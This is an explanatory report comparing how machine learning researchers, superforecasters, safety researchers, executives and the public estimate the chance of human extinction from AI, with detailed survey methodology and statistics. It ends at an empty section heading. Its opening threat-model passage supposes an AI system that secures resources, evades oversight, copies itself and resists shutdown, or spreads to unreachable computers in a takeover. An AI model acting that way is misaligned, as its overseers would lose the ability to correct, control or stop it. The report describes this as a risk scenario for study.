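# How machine learning researchers' estimates of human extinction from AI compare with those of other groups

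## What is being compared, and what do the numbers mean?

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have all estimated the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or do equally permanent damage, and their estimates differ widely. Machine learning researchers gave a median of about 5% in 2023. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38% in 2022. A group of leading AI safety figures gave 25% in February 2026, and some heads of AI companies have said 10 to 25%. A majority of the public tells pollsters that the danger is real. These figures do not all describe the same outcome. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for human extinction by 2100, while the researchers' 5% and the safety group's 25% also include futures where people survive but permanently lose control. The executives mostly did not define the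 disaster they meant, and the polls measure how many people think the danger is real rather than how probable it is.

### How AI could cause extinction

The usual argument is that an AI system could cause human extinction without hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suppose that a company builds a system that can plan and act over long periods, and that it ends up pursuing a different objective from the one its developers intended. Because more resources and continued operation help with many objectives, the system might try to secure both and might treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, though not every capable system would necessarily do this. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes how the system could then evade oversight, copy itself, and resist shutdown before developing biological weapons or crippling infrastructure.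 People might die because they were in the way, or as a side effect. *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says that a system could use human bodies, and the local resources people live on, as material for something else.

AI could also lead to extinction if people used it to cause harm. For example, a state or a terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen, and the system may work exactly as its makers intended.

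The last step on either route is the hardest to argue for. People live all over the planet, and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process that wrecked every government on Earth would still need some further mechanism to reach the survivors. So a person can accept most of the steps and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Six words for disaster

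Sienicki and Sienicki use a strict definition of **extinction**, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that kills billions doesn't count if anyone survives. An AI system would cause extinction in this sense if, for example, it released several engineered pathogens at once and then hunted down the people in bunkers and on islands. Some forecasting questions use a looser definition that includes any fall in the world's population below 5,000. A disaster that left 4,000 survivors would meet that definition, although the species would not be biologically extinct.

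**Disempowerment** means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people survive. It can happen without violence. Governments, courts and firms might hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems do the work better, and each step could be reasonable at the time. Elections might still take place, but no vote could change anything that matters, and people would have no way to regain control. They could still be numerous, healthy and rich. Relying heavily on machines is not disempowerment if people can still change the arrangement.

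In an **AI takeover**, AI systems seize control from humans. They might, for instance, spread to computers their operators cannot reach and then take over power grids, communications and armed drones. A takeover could end in human extinction, or it could leave billions of people alive with no say in what happens to them.

**Existential catastrophe** is the broadest of the terms for permanent harm. It covers extinction and any equally lasting ruin of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. For example, a dictatorship could use AI surveillance and robot police to make revolt permanently impossible. Most people would survive under such a regime, and its rulers may be human.

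The forecasting studies discussed here define a **global catastrophe** as an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years, which today means more than 800 million of roughly eight billion. A virus that a terrorist group designed with AI help would qualify if it killed a billion people in two years, even if the survivors then rebuilt. The 1918 influenza, which Grey and Segerie name as a historical example of a catastrophic event, would not qualify, because its 50 to 100 million deaths were only about 3 to 6% of the people then alive.

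The overlaps between these terms affect the numbers a good deal. Sienicki and Sienicki split the chance of an existential outcome into two branches, which come to this in words:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without any catastrophe)

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance to a global catastrophe from AI and thinks humanity would fail to recover from one in five such catastrophes. That makes the chance of an unrecovered catastrophe 2%. If she gives another 3% to slow disempowerment with no mass death, her total for existential catastrophe is 5%. If she also thinks that only half of the unrecovered catastrophes would kill everyone, her figure for extinction is 1%. With the same beliefs, she would truthfully answer 10% if asked about global catastrophe, 5% if asked about existential catastrophe and 1% if asked about extinction.

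**P(doom)** is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to disaster, usually without specifying what counts as disaster. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong and became common in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. As Axios notes, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People also differ on the deadline, and on whether they are assuming that very advanced AI gets built at all. These differences can change the number substantially. In April 2023, for example, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom): roughly 20% for an AI takeover, and roughly 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

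### The five groups

People count as **machine learning researchers** here if they have published in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research organisation AI Impacts. The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 people answered, 15% of those reached. Researchers chosen this way may never have thought about extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts with strong machine learning skills had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

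**AI safety researchers** are people whose work is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. People seldom choose that work unless they already take the danger seriously. There is no register of safety researchers, so surveys have to find them through an employer, a mailing list or an event. The 25% comes from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, who may not share the views of less senior researchers. Safety researchers and machine learning researchers also overlap, so the 5% is partly based on safety researchers' answers. The ESPAI respondents who let Grace and colleagues thank them by name include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning and now a prominent voice on AI risk, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

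**Superforecasters** are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. Their 0.38% estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held from June to October 2022 and described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 **domain experts**, which here means specialists whom a forecasting study recruits for their knowledge of a subject. Two analysts sorted the XPT's applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The domain experts on AI in such studies are a mixture of technical, policy and safety specialists, so their median cannot be used as the median for machine learning researchers.

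No one has surveyed **AI company leaders**. This group consists of people who run large AI companies and have mentioned a number in public, so it leaves out executives who have never mentioned one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts the figures that industry leaders have mentioned in interviews at about 10 to 25%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given that same range for a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios, and Elon Musk has given about 20%.

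**The public** here means anyone who answered a poll. Pollsters usually ask whether people are worried, or whether they think a danger is real, and report the share who say yes. If 60% of respondents call the danger real, all of them might still think the chance is only 2% and find that alarming, so the 60% is not the public's estimate of the probability.

### What it means to give 5%

A probability of extinction from AI has to be subjective, a measure of how confident a particular person is. An insurer can base a 0.3% annual chance of a house fire on records of many houses, but there are no past encounters between humanity and more capable machines to count. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 5% chance is about as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the only red ball from a bag of twenty without looking. Textbooks often explain subjective probability through betting,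 where 5% means being willing to pay up to five cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event occurs. That explanation works less well for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar.

Subjective probabilities still have to follow rules. The chance of extinction by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100, and the chance of extinction cannot exceed the chance of "extinction or disempowerment" over the same period. People break such rules quite often when they answer quickly. In ESPAI, 196 participants gave some milestone a lower probability for a longer period than for a shorter one, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

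A good forecaster should also be well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If she makes 200 such forecasts, about ten of the events should happen. If forty do, she is underestimating the chance of unlikely events. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Still, others can check a forecaster's calibration, given enough forecasts and outcomes.

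Extinction forecasts cannot be scored against a record of outcomes, because there is only one outcome, it may be many decades away, and nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with slow feedback on accuracy and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes. Even after three quarters of a century, human survival would be only weak evidence for a low forecast over a high one. Suppose one person had given extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38% and another had given it 25%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the first will have given that result a probability of 99.62% and the second 75%, so the evidence will favour the first by a ratio of about four to three.

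Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are just reporting their "gut feeling", according to Axios. He is probably right about most of them, and the numbers are best read as reports of what people believe. Still, someone whose gut feeling is 0.1% would support different policies from someone whose gut feeling is 30%. Grace and colleagues write that the average of many noisy guesses has sometimes been fairly accurate in other fields, but they leave open whether it is here.

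### Median and mean

People within a group give different answers, so those answers have to be summarized as one number. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, 5%. The mean is their sum divided by five, 17.2%. If the highest answer rises from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.2% but the median stays at 5%.

Answers about AI and extinction tend to have this lopsided shape, with many low figures and a long tail of high ones. In ESPAI the median on the main extinction question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a newspaper could correctly report either "5%" or "16%" from the same survey. The median shows where the middle of the group stands, and a few extreme or careless answers barely move it. But it doesn't show how high the highest answers are. The group above would have the same median if its two most worried members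 had said 6%. The mean takes the tail into account, and it is the right figure for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be correct and wants a single probability to act on. The median is safer for comparing groups, partly because most of the studies use it as their headline figure, so group figures from here on are medians unless the text calls them means.

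## What probability do machine learning researchers give?

Machine learning researchers' median estimate was 5% in the newest published ESPAI figures, from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described those results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Other researchers still use the 2023 figures as a benchmark, as in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

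Researchers may have become more worried since the 2023 ESPAI. In that survey, about 35% of those asked said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is only a hint of a change, because the two questions differ and neither measures the probability researchers give to extinction.

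### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors from the five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

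Each person saw only a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire. Nearly everyone got two questions relevant to extinction. The first asked about the overall impact of very advanced AI and was worded the same for everyone. The second asked directly about extinction and came in three versions. About half of the respondents got a broad version, a quarter got one about losing control of AI, and a quarter got one with a time limit of 100 years. Nobody saw more than one version. Because software assigned the versions at random, the three groups should have held much the same views, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

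Only 655 people answered the version with the time limit, because most of the others were given a different version. Some readers have misread this as three quarters of the respondents refusing to answer a question about extinction. Across the three versions, 2,637 of the 2,778 participants (95%) answered.

### The four questions that mention extinction

The broad question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control question had the same outcome but a different cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year question added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the broad question. Respondents could type any number from 0 to 100 for each.

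The overall-impact question instead asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The figures below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and from Grace and colleagues.

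| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A median of 5% is the middle answer, not the share of researchers who expect extinction or a figure they agree on. The often repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction fits only the loss-of-control question, and only if "extinction" is taken to include permanent disempowerment.

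The mean answer to the hundred-year question was slightly lower than the mean for the broad question, as it should be, because the broad question also includes later disasters. Taken at face value, this means respondents expected most of the danger to fall within the next hundred years.

It is harder to explain why the mean for the overall-impact question is only a little over half the mean for the broad question. It ought to be higher, because respondents had to assume that very advanced AI gets built, and because "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. The five answer boxes may have lowered the mean, since someone who would have typed 60% into a single empty box had to leave room for four other outcomes and may have entered a smaller number. The median was 5% for both questions, which makes it a more robust summary of this survey than any of the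 means.

None of these questions covers literal extinction alone, and researchers' estimates for that might be much lower. Grace writes in the AI Impacts document that it is unclear how much of the probability in the answers is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

The 5% median doesn't come from just one kind of researcher. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% on the direct questions among researchers in both universities and industry. The median was also 5% among those who had studied as undergraduates in North America or Europe, but 10% among those who had done so in Asia. It was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Seniority made little difference, as 56% of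 researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

### Why the question about losing control drew a higher number

The answer to the broad question should be at least as high as the answer to the loss-of-control question, because advances in AI could also destroy humanity in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse of a system that people fully control. Yet the median answer was 5% to the broad question and 10% to the loss-of-control question.

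No respondent saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the spread of the answers suggests that chance differences in who got which question would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. In the 2022 survey, the mean was also higher for the question about losing control (20.5%) than for the broad question (15.7%).

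The wording probably did change the answers, but by less than the doubled median suggests. On the broad question 47% of people answered 10% or more, and on the loss-of-control question 51% did. Most people seem to choose round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. A difference of four percentage points was therefore enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, because it raised the share answering 10% or more from just under half to just over half.

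One likely reason for the remaining difference is that an event is easier to imagine when the question names a cause. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake version got higher estimates, although every flood it describes is also a flood in North America. "Future AI advances" is vague in the same way as the first flood question, whereas "human inability to control" AI suggests how extinction could happen.

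Some respondents may also have misread the question. It asks for the chance that people lose control *and* that this leads to extinction or disempowerment, but a hurried reader could take the loss of control as given and estimate only what would follow. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control and, if that happens, a 30% chance of extinction or disempowerment. She should answer 6%, but she will answer 30% if she assumes that control has already been lost.

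The survey doesn't show which of the two medians is closer to what researchers believe. The median for the broad question should be at least as high as the median for losing control, so either the broad question's 5% is too low or the 10% for losing control is too high. AI Impacts takes the cautious reading, that the median researcher gives extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5%. It is reasonable to treat the researchers' figure as uncertain by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the more than tenfold gap between it and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

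### From 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts also asked researchers the overall-impact question in 2016 and 2022. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both years, as it was in 2023. The 2022 survey included the broad question and the loss-of-control question, with medians of 5% and 10%, the same as in 2023. The hundred-year question was new in 2023.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the broad question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the loss-of-control question. These changes are too small to suggest a shift in opinion, especially as only 149 people answered the broad question in 2022. Answers to the overall-impact question, however, suggest that researchers became somewhat less worried. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

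The people surveyed also changed. In 2022 the team wrote to half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 answered. In 2023 it added four venues. The change probably had little effect on the comparison, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like the other respondents.

The steady median is surprising because researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. But the questions asked in both years had no deadline, so a researcher could bring the date forward without changing her probability of disaster. Many people may also simply write 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

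The one exception to the pattern is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate in that survey for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. This is another reason not to read the 5% too exactly, since a researcher who answers 2% and one who answers 5% may not disagree about much.

### What researchers worry about most

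In a larger survey by a team at University College London, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). This seems to conflict with the results above.

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had posted AI papers to a large online preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. Their sample is broader than ESPAI's, since it includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. They think that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, so they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

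People wrote 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. That slightly understates concern about the outcomes in the ESPAI questions, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4%, since some answers may fall into more than one.

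The two surveys are compatible because they measured different things. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity at some point and a 95% chance of flooding the next election with lies. She would give 5% as her probability of extinction, but she may well say misinformation worries her most, because she expects to see it soon. If every researcher answered as she did, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, yet none would name it as their top worry. Conversely, a person who gives extinction a chance of one in a thousand might still worry about it more than anything else, because so much would be lost.

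ESPAI respondents gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and they also ranked more ordinary harms as greater concerns. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. When the team ranked the problems by how many people chose "extreme concern", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, behind inequality and biased decisions.

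Researchers can believe the 5% and still worry more about misinformation, because people mostly don't worry in proportion to probability times harm. The 5% also has no deadline and includes futures in which everyone survives, which makes it easier to set aside than a 5% chance of dying on today's flight, a risk most people would refuse. Still, many of the answers were probably estimates made on the spot rather than beliefs people live by, since only about 10% of ESPAI respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

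O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but their open question supports only the narrower claim that most researchers are mainly concerned about other things. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the team left undefined, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

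## What do superforecasters and other skilled forecasters say?

The machine learning researchers in ESPAI answered a 16-minute questionnaire and didn't have to defend their estimates, while participants in the XPT had up to four months, wrote out their reasons and argued with people who disagreed. At the end of the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Superforecasters also gave very low figures in a smaller study in 2025. But not all skilled forecasters give low figures. A different group with strong records put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

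### How the XPT worked

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, in a post written with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in FRI's post on the AI results, reverses the two numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and biological risks. Only about 30 were AI experts, and the 3% is the median of 29 answers.

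*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with Karger, an economist who was one of the tournament's leaders and is FRI's research director. He said the team spent about six months writing definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

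The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made its final changes.

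Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. FRI offered prizes both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

### Rewarding accuracy before the outcome is known

Prizes for accuracy are easy to award for events two years away but harder to award for distant ones. For forecasts beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

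Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She enters 5% as her own forecast, then guesses that the median superforecaster will say 1% and the median expert 4%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, and her score depends on how close her guesses are to them. Her own forecast doesn't affect her score, so she has no reason to move it towards the other participants' answers, but she also earns nothing directly for getting it right.

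The method relies on the other forecasters being skilled and trying to find the truth. If they are, a good way to predict their answer is to study the same evidence and work out what a careful person would conclude. Someone who has given the subject no thought will probably guess badly.

The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it measures how well participants predict other people's opinions. If both groups were badly wrong about AI, a participant who predicted their answers perfectly would win, and one who saw the mistake would get no credit for it. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast short-range events more accurately, but nobody knows whether that holds for events many decades away. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved, all of them short-run, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters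 get right and wrong*.

The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than their groups as a whole. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. If reciprocal scores indicate long-range accuracy, even the superforecasters' 0.38% may be too high.

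This result is weak evidence, partly because the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may just know each other's views, since they are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts together a lot.

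The scoring may also have favoured people with low estimates whether or not they understood AI better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. People often assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most answers are low, someone who answers 20% and assumes others will answer similarly will score badly, even if 20% is the better estimate.

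### The forecasts

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports. "Extinction" here has the looser definition, which allows a few thousand survivors, and "catastrophe" means a global catastrophe.

| Outcome | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
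| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The relative gap between the two groups is largest for the near future. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. Part of their disagreement is about when the danger arrives, since superforecasters placed more than nine tenths of their extinction risk after 2050, while the experts placed a little under two thirds of theirs there.

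The smallest estimates deserve the least trust. A probability of 0.0001% is one in a million, and few people have practice telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions with true answers between 20% and 80%, and that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities. FRI also found in its survey of the public that the format of the question can change such answers enormously. The superforecasters' 2030 figure is probably best read as a judgment that AI won't cause human extinction by then.

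The experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. Forecasters often argued in team discussions that an AI system would have little reason to go after people in remote places. That is a reason to give extinction a lower probability, but it has little bearing on whether humanity keeps control of its future, a question the XPT didn't include.

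Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so superforecasters' figures weren't lower for every danger. Karger points out that forecasters have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from but no such record for AI.

The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI was the highest figure they gave for any single cause of extinction, about five times their figure for nuclear war (0.074%). However, they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13% for AI. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. That choice is reasonable even at 0.38%, because a 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

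Superforecasters may have given such low figures because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive in time. FRI tested this in a follow-up survey by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arisen by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, more than four times their earlier 0.225% for extinction from AI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

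That conclusion is shaky because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had put extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1%, and experts across all the fields had put it at 6%. The follow-up produced the same figures, so some or all of the apparent increase could come from people counting nuclear war and pandemics as well.

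The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert did. But someone can expect faster progress without expecting more danger, so we can't infer from this what their 0.38% estimate would be today.

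### Why did the debate change so little?

FRI designed the tournament to get people to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and a financial reward for good arguments. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

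If both sides had weighed the evidence impartially, this would be odd, because learning that a capable, well-informed person has reached a very different answer is a reason to move at least part of the way towards it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The sceptics had the same freedom, since their forecasts for 2100 could not soon be proved wrong either.

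The debates may also not have been very good. Several participants described them in comments under FRI's announcement. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, whose notes seemed rushed and whose replies often took more than a week, by which time the commenter had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls, because comment threads seemed a poor way to work through such complicated disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

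Better conversations probably would not have narrowed the disagreement much. FRI later brought together a smaller group of worried and sceptical participants, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants came to understand each other's arguments but their views barely converged.

Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The superforecasters' first answers for extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from zero, which taken literally means certainty that it won't happen, to 21.9%, which is more than 200,000 times the group's final median of one in a million.

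### A second set of low figures

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with FRI on a pilot study of what might happen if AI began to automate AI research (METR, 2025). Ten superforecasters and eight specialists in forecasting AI estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, and the AI specialists' was above 18%.

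The two groups were much closer on how fast AI itself would advance. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by the computing power that would have been needed to get the same improvement without better algorithms. Superforecasters gave this threefold speed-up an 8% chance and experts 20%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had overtaken human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the figures became 18% and 20.5%. But when they supposed that the speed-up had happened, they still disagreed just as sharply about the four extreme events.

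None of the four events is extinction, and a doubling of energy consumption might be a sign of great prosperity. The superforecasters' low answers in this study therefore seem to reflect doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, for better or worse, rather than confidence that it will be safe. Many superforecasters cited technical and physical obstacles in their written explanations, which fits this interpretation. The exact medians don't mean much, because there were only 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. But the gap between 0.5% and 18% is too wide to explain by rounding or a slightly different reading of the question.

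### Good forecasters with higher numbers

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. In a write-up of the XPT, Hadshar quoted the site's figures at the time as 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10%. The extinction figure is five times the superforecasters' and closer to the experts' 3%. These numbers are old, and the site's forecasts change as users revise their answers.

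The best-known high estimate from people with a forecasting record comes from Samotsvety (2022), a small group that began as a team on a forecasting platform and then invited others who had done very well in public competitions. A few members are also superforecasters. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, eleven members put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Misaligned AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

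Samotsvety calculated the 25% by dropping the highest and lowest answers, converting the rest to odds, and taking their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. For example, if the remaining answers were 5%, 20% and 60%, the odds would be about 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is about 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 21%. That is close to the median of 20% and below the ordinary mean of 28%.

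Samotsvety's 25% isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a takeover that left everyone alive would count towards Samotsvety's figure but not towards either of the XPT's outcomes. Still, the difference in wording probably can't explain the whole gap. A superforecaster who gave 25% to an AI takeover and 2.13% to an AI catastrophe would have to believe that more than nine in ten takeovers would not kill a tenth of humanity within five years. Some people may believe that, but it would be a surprising view for the typical superforecaster.

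Samotsvety's members had studied the subject more than most forecasters. Nearly all had at least skimmed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. They may have understood the danger better than the XPT's superforecasters did, or they may have spent more time with one side's best arguments. The group published no explanations with its forecasts, so readers cannot check which is more likely.

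Some members of Samotsvety joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the world's most serious problems. The group therefore calculated a separate estimate of 14% for the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in the movement before they joined. That is well below 25%, but still far above any of the median superforecaster's estimates about AI. It is also sensitive to individual answers, because dropping the highest and lowest of the five leaves only three.

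A commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which were among the few forecasters the blogger Scott Alexander singled out for strong results after his 2023 forecasting contest, both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that a handful of names picked by one blogger is weak evidence. It shows that some very good forecasters are worried, but not that the best ones generally are. Samotsvety's own members also disagreed with each other, with estimates of the chance of AI takeover ranging from 3% to 91.5%.

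## What do AI safety researchers and AI company leaders say?

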